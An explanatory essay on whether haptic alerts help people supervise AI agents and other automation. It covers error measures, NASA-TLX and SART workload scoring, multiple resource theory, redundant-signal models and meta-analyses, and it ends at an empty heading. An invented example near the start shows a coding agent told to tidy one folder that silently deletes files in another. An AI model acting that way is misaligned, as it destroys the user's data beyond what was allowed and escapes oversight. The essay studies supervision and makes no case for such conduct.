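# Visual and haptic alerts for people who supervise AI agents and other automated systems

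## Supervising automation and measuring how well it is done

In supervisory control, a person watches one or more automated systems and steps in only when needed. Operators in power-plant control rooms and remote drone pilots have long worked this way, and people who hand tasks to AI agents increasingly do too. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. Most alerts from these systems are visual, but some designs add a haptic signal, felt through touch, such as a vibration at the wrist or a force on a control stick. To judge whether adding haptic signals reduces supervisors' errors and how it affects their workload (the mental effort the task takes), we need to know what supervisors do and how researchers measure their performance.

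A programmer might have four coding agents running. One has stopped to ask permission to install a software library. Another, which she told to tidy a single folder, has started deleting files in a different one. The request triggers a badge on her screen and perhaps a buzz on her watch, while the deletions appear only as lines in a scrolling log that looks like all the others. She deals with the request, which could have waited an hour, and doesn't find out about the deletions until that evening.

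The example is invented, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, lists the silent editing and deletion of files among the things agents may do. Touch changes how a signal reaches the supervisor, but a better vibration would not have saved the files in the example, because the software had detected nothing and so had no signal to send.

### Why people watch automation poorly

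A supervisor has to check the state of a system deliberately, whereas someone who does the job by hand learns it while working. Knisely, Joyner and Vaughn-Cooke (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis and workload classification*, worked out the basic sequence of control-room work with staff of the US Naval Air Systems Command: the operator passively monitors the system, receives an alert or some other indication, carries out a procedure, and then monitors how the system responds. Overseeing agents follows a similar sequence but starts earlier, since developers also revise plans with agents before a run, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents. A supervisor who monitors several agents also has to decide which ones deserve scrutiny. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the supervisor's attention as the scarce resource and relies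 on escalation policies, which are criteria for when an agent should pause and ask, to allocate it. These criteria weigh the disruption of interrupting a person against the risk of an irreversible mistake, but they don't help when an agent's software fails to detect that the agent has strayed.

People do the passive step badly for more than one reason. One is loss of vigilance, the tendency to detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006), a survey of 550 studies, cites research in which an apparently undemanding vigilance task imposed an extremely high workload because it was boring, so the lapse is not idleness. Another reason is that checking rarely turns up a problem when an agent's work is sound, say, 99 times in 100. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative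 AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

Being out of the loop is a different problem, in which the person may notice that something has happened but no longer knows enough about the state of the system to deal with it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this an irony of automation, since the more the system does, the less practice and context the operator has when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents and add approval fatigue, in which users who face one permission prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar case and notes that the volume of activity compounds with the number of agents. Both works reason largely from older research on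 automation, and neither measures how quickly these problems develop in someone supervising four agents.

### Attracting attention, describing the problem, supporting the decision

An interface can do three jobs for the supervisor. It can attract attention ("look at the clean-up agent"), describe what is wrong ("it is deleting files outside its folder"), and support the decision ("stop it and restore these 14 files"). A plain vibration does only the first. Knisely and colleagues' breakdown of alert detection suggests where touch might save effort. Detecting a visual alert takes five steps, including dividing up the visual field and picking out the salient signal, whereas detecting a vibrotactile alert (one delivered by vibration on the skin) takes three: perceiving it, identifying it, and holding it in memory. These steps come from analysis rather than measurement, but they fit multiple resource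 theory, which holds that the senses draw on partly separate mental capacities. For both kinds of alert, the breakdown ends with a pattern held in memory, and the supervisor must still work out what it means and what to do about it.

In the experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment exposed the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. For instance, one billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

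Of 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28. The other 43 failures divide up as follows:

- In 6 cases the participant relied on the supplied checks alone.
- In 23 the participant checked further but only in a generic way, for example by asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 5 the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5 the participant produced evidence of the defect and misread it.
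- In 4 the participant recognised the defect and failed to repair it.

In 37 of the 43 failures, the person had already gone beyond the required check. A signal that means only "look here" is most directly suited to the other 6. In 33 of the 37, the person needed a description of the problem, and in the remaining 4, the person needed help acting on it.

That division probably understates the value of an attention signal for someone with many agents. Participants had one agent and one finished piece of work in front of them, so they already knew where to look. Some of their generic checks might also have been sharper if something had put them on guard. Consistent with this, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues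 call the result suggestive. Participants readily caught the visible failures, but these combined an attention signal with a description of the fault, and the design cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Counting errors

Studies of alerts often use four measures. A miss is an event that needed a response and got none in time. A wrong response is one that came in time but did not fit the event, such as approving a deletion that should have been rejected. A false alarm is an alert raised when nothing needed attention. Response time is the time from the event, or from the alert, to the supervisor's action.

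The first three are easy to confuse once both a detector and a person are involved. Suppose four agents take 1,000 actions in a day, of which 10 need the supervisor. The software raises alerts for 8 of those 10 and for 50 of the 990 harmless actions. The supervisor responds in time to 6 of the 8, but 1 of her responses is wrong. There are then 4 misses, 2 because the software raised no alert and 2 because she did not respond to one. The false-alarm rate is about 5% of harmless actions (50 of 990), but 86% of the alerts are false (50 of 58), and a study can report either figure under much the same name. A more noticeable alert, by vibration or otherwise, can prevent at most 2 of the 4 misses, because the software raised no alert for the other 2.

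Response time can also mislead. If researchers measure it from the alert, the result leaves out the delay before detection. Missed events have no response time, so a display can look better on average when people respond faster but to fewer events. Faster work is also not always better. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

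### Workload: the NASA-TLX

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in during or after a task. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, some of them on supervisory control. The finished version has six scales, each scored from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and the person's own performance. The performance scale runs from good at 0 to poor at 100, and this order has confused some people, according to NASA's manual.

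The original procedure also weights the scales. The rater sees all 15 possible pairs and picks, for each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the rater picked it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The overall score is:

workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

For the programmer with four agents, an invented set of answers might look like this:

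| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Frustration | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 930 |

Her weighted score is 930 ÷ 15 = 62. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings, which gives 290 ÷ 6, or about 48. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) describes this "raw TLX" as common practice now. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions; the raw one was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) warns that the choice can still matter in a particular case. Suppose a vibrating alert lowers the programmer's mental demand by 15 points and raises her frustration by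 15. Her weighted score falls from 62 to 59, while her raw score stays the same. A designer would want to know that she now finds the work easier but more annoying. Neither score shows this, which is a good reason to report the six scales separately.

The weighting has technical faults too. *Weight watchers* points out that raters cannot directly mark two scales as equally important, and that anyone who answers the 15 comparisons consistently must give the top scale a weight of 0.33 (5 out of 15), whether it dominated the task or only just came first. More basically, *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions the scores' level of measurement, which determines whether adding and averaging them makes sense. Hart herself concedes that the preceding task can affect a rating, and that no agreed "redline" marks the point at which workload is too high. A single TLX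 score, such as 62, therefore means little, but scores are useful for comparing two displays that the same people used for the same task.

### Situation awareness: SART

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks people to rate their own after the task, on three dimensions: how well they understood the situation, how much attention they had to supply to it, and how much attention the situation demanded. The score is:

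situation awareness = understanding + supply − demand

If the programmer rates her understanding at 5 out of 7, her supply of attention at 6 and the demand at 4, her score is 7. If adding a fifth agent raises demand to 6 while her understanding stays the same, her score drops to 5. SART therefore includes a measure of workload, so a link between low SART scores and high workload is partly a product of the formula.

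*Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared workload with situation awareness in thirty people. They watched five insect-like objects move about a screen. After the objects vanished, they had to identify each one, show where it had been, and predict where one of them was heading. People who reported higher workload on the NASA-TLX had lower situation awareness scores on the SART. They also identified the objects less accurately and made larger errors in predicting movement, and neither of these measures is calculated from workload ratings. The study did not deliberately vary workload, so it cannot establish cause. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that situation awareness was about 20% lower as workload rose among people operating unmanned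 vehicles. Hart's older survey found positive correlations between the two in some cases, negative correlations in others, and sometimes none, so the relation seems to depend on the task.

A deeper problem with SART is that people cannot rate their awareness of something they never noticed. The programmer who has not seen the deletions will report that she understood the situation well. Researchers can avoid this by freezing the task and asking people about its current state, as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier systematic reviews, found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, but also concerns about its usability. As Xiao and colleagues note, freezing a monitoring task interrupts it and may change where people direct their attention, which is awkward in a study of alerts.

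### What self-ratings can show, and why errors need their own column

In the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing one person's checks with each other. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on the five-point scale, for the one they caught. Across people, higher ratings did not identify the more careful checkers. Self-ratings can show that a display changed how the work felt to its users, but they are poor evidence that a given supervisor has things under control.

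The TLX has the same weakness, because one of its six scales is the person's rating of their own performance. A supervisor who misses an event without knowing it will rate her performance as good, which lowers her workload score.

Errors and workload can also change independently. People often stay accurate by trying harder, so their workload rises while their performance holds steady, and errors appear only later. High workload is not always harmful, either. In a companion experiment to their task analysis, Knisely and colleagues found that performance was worse when workload had large, sudden spikes and better when it was elevated but steady. Low workload can also reflect poor supervision, since a programmer who approves every request without reading it would probably report that the work was easy. If a new alert lowers her TLX score, it may have made the agents easier to supervise, or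 it may have led her to stop watching between buzzes. Researchers can tell which happened only by counting what she missed.

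## Why a second sensory channel might help

A haptic alert could reduce a supervisor's misses for two reasons. The first, from multiple resource theory, is that she may have mental capacity to spare for touch while her eyes are busy. The second, from research on redundant cues, which repeat in another modality what the screen already shows, is that the vibration may give her another chance to notice something she would have missed on the screen. The two reasons lead to different predictions about when touch should help most, which matters because people who supervise AI agents are sometimes overloaded and sometimes barely watching.

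### Multiple resource theory

In 1973, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described mental effort as a single pool that all tasks draw on. Under this model, visual and haptic alerts that took equal effort to process would disrupt other tasks equally. Kahneman acknowledged that the model did not explain all interference between tasks. Christopher Wickens, a human factors specialist, later reviewed more than 50 studies in which people did two tasks at once. He examined whether the tasks used the same mental structures and whether making one task harder made people worse at the other. If it didn't, the tasks presumably drew on separate pools.

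Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, sorts these supplies along four dimensions:

- **Stage.** Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- **Code.** Spatial material uses different resources from words.
- **Modality.** Hearing uses different resources from seeing, but only while the person is perceiving the signal. The distinction disappears once she starts thinking about it.
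- **Visual channel.** Focal vision, which people use for reading and recognising objects, is separate from ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field and picks up orientation and movement.

Two tasks interfere more when they share more of these resources, and Wickens gives a rough score for how much. Each task counts 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair then gets a point for each dimension on which both tasks need the same resource, so the total runs from 0 to 8. Suppose the programmer with four agents is reading a long log, which is difficult, when an alert arrives that is easy to take in. If we treat touch as a further modality, the scores might look like this:

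| Alert | Difficulty of both tasks | Resources shared with reading the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written message on the screen | 3 | Stage, code, modality, visual channel | 7 |
| Movement at the edge of the screen | 3 | Stage, modality | 5 |
| Spoken message | 3 | Stage, code | 5 |
| Plain vibration | 3 | Stage | 4 |

The written message does worst because it competes with the log on every dimension and she cannot look at both texts at once. The vibration does best, but movement at the edge of the screen is close behind, so a designer might get much of the benefit from a visual alert. The advantage of touch also depends on a simple signal. If she has to decode a pattern, and that makes the alert a difficult task, its interference score rises to 5. If she decodes it by reciting a rule in words ("two short buzzes means the clean-up agent"), the score rises to 6. These ratings are illustrative,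 and the scale only ranks the alerts, so a score of 4 doesn't mean half the interference of 8.

Horrey and Wickens tested a version of this score against driving-simulator data in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness*. Drivers faced three levels of road difficulty while doing a second task, which they heard, read on a head-up display or read lower down in the car. According to Wickens, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards and 92% of the variation in how well they did the second task. Such high percentages are easier to reach with only nine conditions to fit. The model also failed to predict lane keeping. Drivers can hold a lane with ambient vision, which that version of the model left out, and they prioritized steering over the other tasks.

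Laboratory work on simpler tasks supports the modality dimension more directly. *Separate attentional resources for vision and audition* reports experiments that measured the smallest differences in contrast and pitch that people could detect, with and without a second task. A second task in the same sense roughly doubled this threshold for vision and quadrupled it for hearing, while a second task in the other sense caused practically no interference. However, judging pitch is very different from judging whether a deletion was a mistake, and on Wickens's account, using separate senses helps only with perception.

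None of this evidence involves touch. The model doesn't yet include that sense, and Wickens lists adding it among the remaining challenges. Castle (2007), in a thesis on haptic displays, took the theory to imply that touch would not interfere with sight or hearing at all. She also gave a reason to doubt this prediction, which assumes that the brain processes each sense separately before combining them, whereas neuroscience findings suggest that the division is much less clear.

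### Busy eyes and idle eyes

Multiple resource theory is easy to overinterpret. Wickens was still addressing this problem in 2024 in *The Multiple Resource Theory and Model. Some Misconceptions in Data Interpretations*, a paper for the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. His 2008 article had already set limits on the theory that matter for haptic alerts.

Using separate resources does not remove all interference from a second signal. A visual task and an auditory task still compete for general perceptual resources, and there is no obvious reason why touch would be different. The score also only compares one design with another, so a designer cannot use it to judge whether performance will be acceptable. Nor can a designer use it to predict which of two competing tasks will suffer, because that depends on which one the person favours.

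The most important limit of multiple resource theory concerns workload. Wickens distinguishes situations where a person has spare capacity from those where the tasks together demand more than the person has. The theory is useful mainly when the person is overloaded, because it predicts how much performance will fall.

If the programmer is working through a difficult change from one agent when another starts deleting files, multiple resource theory applies, and it supports using a vibration rather than another message on the screen. If she is half watching four quiet logs, her problem is more likely to be the loss of vigilance described in section one, and a shortage of visual resources cannot explain what she misses. A vibration might still help her, because she can feel it wherever she is looking, but a sound would have the same advantage. An experiment whose participants look away from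 the alert screen may therefore show a large benefit from touch without testing the theory.

The theory's implications for workload scores are weaker still. Wickens points out that subjective measures generally don't distinguish which resources a task uses. Moving an alert from the screen to the wrist could therefore reduce the programmer's visual load without changing her NASA-TLX score. She would also still have to decide whether the deletions matter, which uses the same resources however she learned of them.

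### Two chances to notice

Sending the same alert through two senses could help even if all the senses drew on a single pool of attention. Suppose 1,000 events each trigger a badge on the programmer's screen and a buzz at her wrist. She would notice 70% of the events with the badge alone and 80% with the buzz alone. If her misses on the two signals are independent, the chance of missing both is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. She would then miss 60 events with both signals, compared with 200 with the buzz alone.

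Independence is a strong assumption, because some causes of a miss affect both signals. She may be asleep, out of the room with her watch on the desk, or too absorbed to notice either one. Suppose she is disengaged from both signals for 100 of the 1,000 events, and her overall rates for each signal alone stay at 70% and 80%. Those 100 events account for 100 of her 300 missed badges and 100 of her 200 missed buzzes, so she misses 200 badges and 100 buzzes over the other 900 events. If those remaining misses are independent, she misses both signals for 900 × 2/9 × 1/9 events, or about 22. Adding the 100 gives 122, or about 12% of all events.

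| How the misses overlap | Events missed with both signals, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| She never misses both signals for the same event | 0 |
| Misses on the two signals are independent | 60 |
| She is disengaged from both for 10% of events | 122 |
| Whenever she misses the buzz, she misses the badge too | 200 |

Testing each signal separately would give the same 70% and 80% in all four rows, so a researcher cannot tell from those tests how well the pair will do. In the third row, even a buzz strong enough that she never missed it while engaged would reduce the total only from 122 to 100.

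Events that the software fails to detect (counted separately in section one) would add to the misses in every row because they produce neither a badge nor a buzz.

### The race model and Miller's inequality

Unlike detection rates, response times can reveal whether the brain combines the two signals or just uses whichever arrives first. People tend to respond faster to signals in two senses than to a signal in one, an effect called the redundancy gain. The gain extends to touch. *The effects of substitute multisensory feedback on task performance* (Cooper, Milella and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment on simple detection in which people were fastest when sight, sound and touch all carried the signal.

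A redundancy gain can occur even if the two signals are never combined. Suppose the programmer takes either 400 or 600 milliseconds to detect a badge, each half the time, and the same is true of a buzz. She then takes 500 milliseconds on average to detect either signal alone. If both arrive together and she responds to whichever she detects first, she is slow only when both detections are slow. That happens a quarter of the time if the detection times vary independently, so her average drops to 450 milliseconds. The race model explains redundancy gains in this way. The rival account, coactivation, holds that activation from the two signals adds up and so triggers a response sooner.

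In 1982 the psychologist Jeff Miller derived a limit on how fast a race can be:

P(T_both ≤ t) ≤ P(T_vision ≤ t) + P(T_touch ≤ t), for every time t

Here P(T ≤ t) is the proportion of alerts to which the person has responded by time t. In a race, she can respond to a combined alert by time t only if at least one of the two signals has been processed by then, and the chance of at least one of two events cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. Suppose that by 300 milliseconds she has responded to 10% of badges and 15% of buzzes. A race then allows responses to at most 25% of combined alerts by that time. If she has responded to 35%, a race alone cannot explain the result.

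The inequality is useful in large part because it doesn't assume independence. *Redundant signals effect*, a tutorial on the test, advises against the formula behind the 6% figure above, which does. But the test does assume context invariance, which means that a badge takes just as long to process when a buzz comes with it as when it appears alone. If the buzz makes the programmer more alert and so speeds up her vision, her responses could break the limit without coactivation. Responses within the limit don't prove a race either, since modest coactivation could also produce them.

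The test also works only for fast responses. Once the programmer has noticed 70% of badges and 80% of buzzes, the limit is 150%, which no result can exceed. An experiment could therefore find that people never miss a combined alert and still provide no evidence of integration. Researchers must also keep missed alerts in the calculation. Response-time studies usually drop them, but according to the tutorial, that is wrong for this test because it makes real violations harder to find. Lucky guesses have a similar effect, since they raise the left side of the inequality once and the right side twice. Researchers can correct for them by including trials with no signal and counting how often people respond anyway.

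In *Timecourse of coactivation in bimodal divided attention*, Miller (1986) gave practised participants visual and auditory signals up to 167 milliseconds apart, and they responded faster than the race model allows. Morey, Thomas and McCarley tested 120 students on targets at the edge of their vision, in some cases while the students also did a manual tracking task. But in the first two of their three experiments, the students processed redundant targets less efficiently than a standard race model predicts, which suggests that the targets competed for limited processing capacity. Multiple resource theory would predict this competition because both targets were visual. Experiments with touch are needed to test whether a visual badge and a vibration would also compete.

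A gain of 50 milliseconds hardly matters to someone supervising AI agents, since the permission request in section one could have waited an hour. The mechanism matters more because it affects when the second signal should come. Coactivation calls for signals close together in time, but a backup signal can come later, and delaying it may even help. A buzz a minute after an unanswered badge might come when the programmer is back at her desk, so she could catch some of the 100 events she misses when both signals arrive while she is disengaged.

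### What a vibration might cost

A vibration may take attention away from the current task instead of using spare capacity. Wickens notes that sounds can do this, an effect called auditory pre-emption, and that the resulting switches are often clearly not the best use of attention. Touch may well do the same. Like a spoken message, a buzz is over in a moment and can't be checked later, so a person has a reason to deal with it at once. The programmer might respond to the buzz promptly and lose her place in the change she was reviewing. A study that measured only her response to the alert would record this as a success. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier work in which sound and touch cues made people less accurate and people found them distracting and annoying.

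Badly matched signals may also interfere with each other. *Advanced Multimodal Solutions for Information Presentation*, a review for NASA by Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper, reports that people respond faster to simultaneous signals from the same place, whereas signals that differ in place or time can suppress a response. The match need not be perfect, but a badge in the corner of a monitor is some distance from a buzz on the wrist, and a phone or watch may add a delay. The review also reports that people respond more slowly when they have to switch to a sense they seldom use. This is a particular problem for haptic alerts, because a well-designed system would raise few of them. An experiment with a buzz every ten seconds could make touch look better than it would be for a supervisor who feels two buzzes a day.

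Location is also hard to convey through vibration on the wrist. A driver who feels a vibration on the left side of the seat can look left, because the seat stays aligned with the road. A watch strap turns with the wrist, so the wearer has to work out which direction a vibration indicates each time she moves her hand. An AI agent has no physical location for a vibration to indicate. The designer can match positions on the skin to windows on the screen, but this stops working when the programmer rearranges the windows. The designer can instead ask her to memorise an arbitrary code.

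A designer can vary the strength, rhythm, duration and position of a vibration, but without a good deal of practice people can reliably identify only a handful of patterns. Recognising a single vibration in the middle of other work is much harder than telling apart two that come one after the other. A code that distinguishes four agents and three levels of urgency needs 12 patterns. *Multimodal cueing* (Baldwin, Spence and colleagues, 2012) includes the complexity of the information among the issues that should govern the choice of modality. Text is much better suited to complex information, because a line on the screen can name the agent, the folder and the number of files.

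### Repeating information and adding it

If a badge and a buzz both mean "an agent needs permission", the buzz is redundant. Suppose instead that the watch buzzes only when an agent deletes files outside its folder, while the screen shows those deletions as ordinary log lines. The buzz now adds information, because nothing on the screen marks the deletions as a problem. The programmer would almost certainly catch more of them, but much of the improvement would come from the software that recognised them, so a red banner might have worked just as well.

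Many experiments on haptic displays do not separate these two effects. They compare an ordinary screen with a screen plus a vibration that conveys something new, and attribute the whole improvement to touch. The effects can mix even in a careful design, such as the study by Cooper and colleagues. The researchers gave seventeen people different combinations of sounds, vibrations and visual cues to mark critical events as they changed a wheel on a virtual racing car. People did best with cues in several senses, and both sound and touch had significant effects on performance. But the cues replaced feedback that a real wheel would have given and the simulation lacked. To the extent that the cues marked the same events, the overall effect of touch averages trials where vibration was the only cue, and so added information, with trials where it repeated another cue.

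A cleaner experiment would give one group a visual message about the out-of-folder deletions, a second group the same message by vibration, and a third group both. Comparing the first group with people who had only the original screen would show how much the information helps, and comparing the three groups with each other would show what touch adds. The signals would also have to be about equally noticeable, which Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper say researchers rarely establish beforehand. Otherwise, a strong vibration may work better than a faint badge only because it is easier to notice.

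When a second channel adds information instead of repeating what the first conveys, a person may have to combine the two. Spreading tasks across different resources helps when a person can deal with them separately, but Boles and Wickens found that people who have to integrate information from several sources can do better if the sources use the same resources. If a vibration indicates how serious a deletion is while the screen shows which files have gone, the programmer has to put the two together before she can act. She might do better with both on the screen, even though she would have more to look at.

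### Predictions that experiments can test

These arguments lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- If touch helps by using spare capacity, a vibration should reduce misses most when the supervisor's eyes are busy with reading or searching. A benefit just as large when she has little to do would suggest that the vibration was simply stronger, or that it reached her while she was looking away.
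- With both signals, people should miss fewer events than with the better signal alone. Multiplying the two single-signal miss rates gives the figure to expect if misses are independent, and any excess over it shows how often one lapse defeats both signals. Researchers need a touch-only condition to work this out.
- If the brain integrates the signals, the fastest responses should break Miller's limit when the signals come close together and stop doing so as the gap widens. If the vibration is only a backup, a delayed one should catch some events that a simultaneous one does not.
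- If vibrations pre-empt other work, people should make more errors in their main task, or take longer over it, just after a vibration.
- A redundant vibration should reduce misses but do little about wrong responses. One that identifies the agent or the problem could reduce both, until the patterns become too numerous to tell apart and wrong responses rise again.
- Workload should fall mainly among people who were overloaded before they had the vibration.

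## Meta-analyses of combined cues

In meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, people respond faster on average when a vibration accompanies a visual cue. It is much less certain that they also make fewer errors, and very little of the evidence comes from people supervising automation. Most individual experiments on touch are small, and their tasks differ too much for a single result to predict reliably what will happen elsewhere.

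The experiments measure everything from milliseconds to targets hit, so a meta-analysis converts their results to a common unit. The usual one in this field is Hedges' g. For response times, it is:

g = (mean time without the added cue − mean time with it) ÷ standard deviation

Analysts then shrink the result slightly for experiments with few participants. A positive g means the cue helped. Suppose programmers take 5 seconds on average to respond to a badge, and 4.24 seconds when their watches buzz as well. If the standard deviation, which measures how much the times vary, is 2 seconds, then g is 0.76 ÷ 2, or 0.38. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer with the buzz would respond faster than one without it about 61% of the time. With a g of 0.84, that would rise to 72%. But in a laboratory task where the standard deviation is 100 milliseconds, a g of 0.38 is a saving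 of 38 milliseconds, which would make no difference to someone supervising agents.

### Adding touch to a visual display

Burke, Prewett and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing the effects of visual-auditory and visual-tactile feedback on user performance*, pooled 43 studies that compared visual feedback alone with visual feedback plus sound or touch. Sun, Ren and Cao summarize the findings in *Effects of Multimodal Error Feedback on Human Performance in Steering Tasks*, reporting that the added sound or touch improved performance and shortened reaction times but had little effect on error rates. A companion analysis, limited to adding touch to vision, found a gain of 0.38 overall, 0.63 for reaction time and 0.62 for performance scores. The overall figure is well below the other two, probably because of the results for errors.

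This result may be only weak evidence against using vibrations to reduce a supervisor's errors, because the experiments in the companion analysis include people using a force-feedback mouse, scrolling through documents and fitting a peg into a virtual hole. In a pointing task, an error is typically a click outside the target, which is closer to a wrong response than to a missed signal. There is little reason to expect a redundant vibration to prevent wrong responses.

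An experiment with 31 infantry soldiers shows why missed signals and wrong responses need separate counts. Elliott, Mortimer and Skinner (2019), in *Tactile Displays for Soldier Systems*, compared ordinary hand signals with vibration patterns on a vest while the soldiers walked, climbed and crawled. The soldiers detected every vibration signal but missed some hand signals. Their accuracy in identifying the signals they detected did not differ significantly between the two systems. An overall error rate would have combined a clear reduction in misses with an uncertain effect on wrong responses. The vest also had an advantage because a soldier has to be looking at a colleague to see a hand signal.

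Later analyses also found benefits from adding touch. *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance* (Prewett, Elliott and colleagues, 2012) pooled 45 studies and found that vibration improved performance both when added to an existing visual cue and when added to a task that had no cue. Elliott and colleagues describe a 2009 review of 64 studies that reached a similar conclusion about redundant cues and found touch particularly helpful when it supplied additional information, such as alerts or directions. Linda Elliott and Michael Coovert worked on all of these analyses, which probably share many experiments, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analyses would be.

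A more recent set of five meta-analyses, *When to use vibrotactile displays?* (2022), includes three on redundancy, in which designers add touch to vision, to sound, or to both. The gains depended on the kind of information and on what else people were doing, so a designer cannot count on the average benefit in every case.

In Sun and colleagues' own experiment, redundancy didn't help. Twelve students used a stylus to trace a path through a circular tunnel on a tablet, and the computer signalled whenever they strayed outside it. They strayed least with vibration alone, or with vibration, sound and a colour change together. With vibration and the colour change but no sound, they did no better than with no feedback. Sun and colleagues suggest that people traced more carefully to avoid the vibration, which many found disturbing, but this doesn't explain why adding a colour change would remove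 the benefit. The experiment had only twelve people for eight conditions, so that result may be due to chance.

### Replacing vision with touch

Replacing a visual badge with a buzz is riskier than adding a buzz to the badge. In the 45-study analysis, some of the benefits of vibration shrank when it replaced a visual cue, and others depended on how complex the information was. Prewett and colleagues conclude that vibration can effectively replace a visual alert but not a visual direction cue. *When to use vibrotactile displays?* likewise found touch more beneficial than vision for alerts, and also when people had another visual task. For the programmer with four agents, a buzz could therefore replace a visual alert to check on them, but it would be a poor substitute for a screen that shows which agent needs her and why.

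*When to use vibrotactile displays?* found little evidence of a difference between touch and sound. This suggests that much of their advantage over vision comes from reaching people wherever they are looking. A designer might still prefer vibration for other reasons, such as not disturbing others in the office.

### Warnings for drivers

The largest set of intervals comes from driving. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers’ Response Time*, drew on 60 articles, which they count as 308 individual studies. They looked only at response time, so their analysis gives no results for errors or workload. These are the comparisons that bear most closely on touch, with positive values meaning faster responses after the change:

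| Change in the warning | g | 95% interval | Variation between studies (tau²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no warning to vision | 0.83 | −0.50 to 2.16 | 0.85 |
| From no warning to touch | 0.77 | 0.22 to 1.32 | 0.72 |
| From vision to touch | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.37 | 0.92 |
| From sound to touch | 0.11 | −0.40 to 0.61 | 0.71 |
| From touch to touch and vision | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.76 | 0.12 |
| From touch to touch and sound | 0.46 | 0.10 to 0.82 | 0.21 |
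| From sound to sound and touch | 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.72 | 0.20 |
| From vision and sound to all three | 0.54 | −0.49 to 1.57 | 0.48 |

Replacing a visual warning with touch made drivers faster, and so did combining touch with sound. The intervals for adding vision to touch, and for adding touch to vision and sound, both include zero. Zhu and colleagues report that visual warnings produced no significant benefit over no warning, which doesn't show that they are ineffective. The estimate for vision is slightly higher than the one for touch, but it is so imprecise that the true average could be anything from a substantial harm to a very large benefit.

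Zhu and colleagues give no estimate for going from vision alone to vision and touch, the comparison of most interest to someone designing a screen for supervisors. Their estimates of 0.74 for going from vision to touch and 0.36 for going from touch to both can't be added to give a gain of 1.10, because they come from different sets of experiments. For example, vision and touch have almost the same advantage over no warning, yet touch is 0.74 ahead when experiments compare the two directly.

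The last column gives tau², which estimates how much the true effect varies from one study to another. Its square root is the standard deviation of the true effects. For replacing vision with touch, that standard deviation is about 0.96, larger than the average effect of 0.74. If the effects follow a bell curve, drivers would respond more slowly to touch than to vision in about 22% of settings like these. A designer can't tell from the average whether touch will be slower than vision in a particular product.

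Takeover requests, an automated car's signals for the driver to resume control, come closer to supervision. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026) pooled 19 studies of how quickly drivers respond to them. Drivers generally responded faster to haptic requests than to visual ones, and combining modalities could improve on touch alone. They often responded faster to vibration at the hand than in the seat, though this depended on the context. Lan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Investigating the effect of haptic feedback-based takeover request in supporting takeover performance*, also pooled 19 studies but describes haptic feedback to the hand as superior to multimodal feedback. Both statements could be true if a second modality mainly helps when the vibration comes through the seat, where it may be less effective. Until someone tests that directly, the takeover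 studies support using haptic requests instead of visual ones more strongly than they support adding visual requests to haptic ones.

### Effects on the task that the alert interrupts

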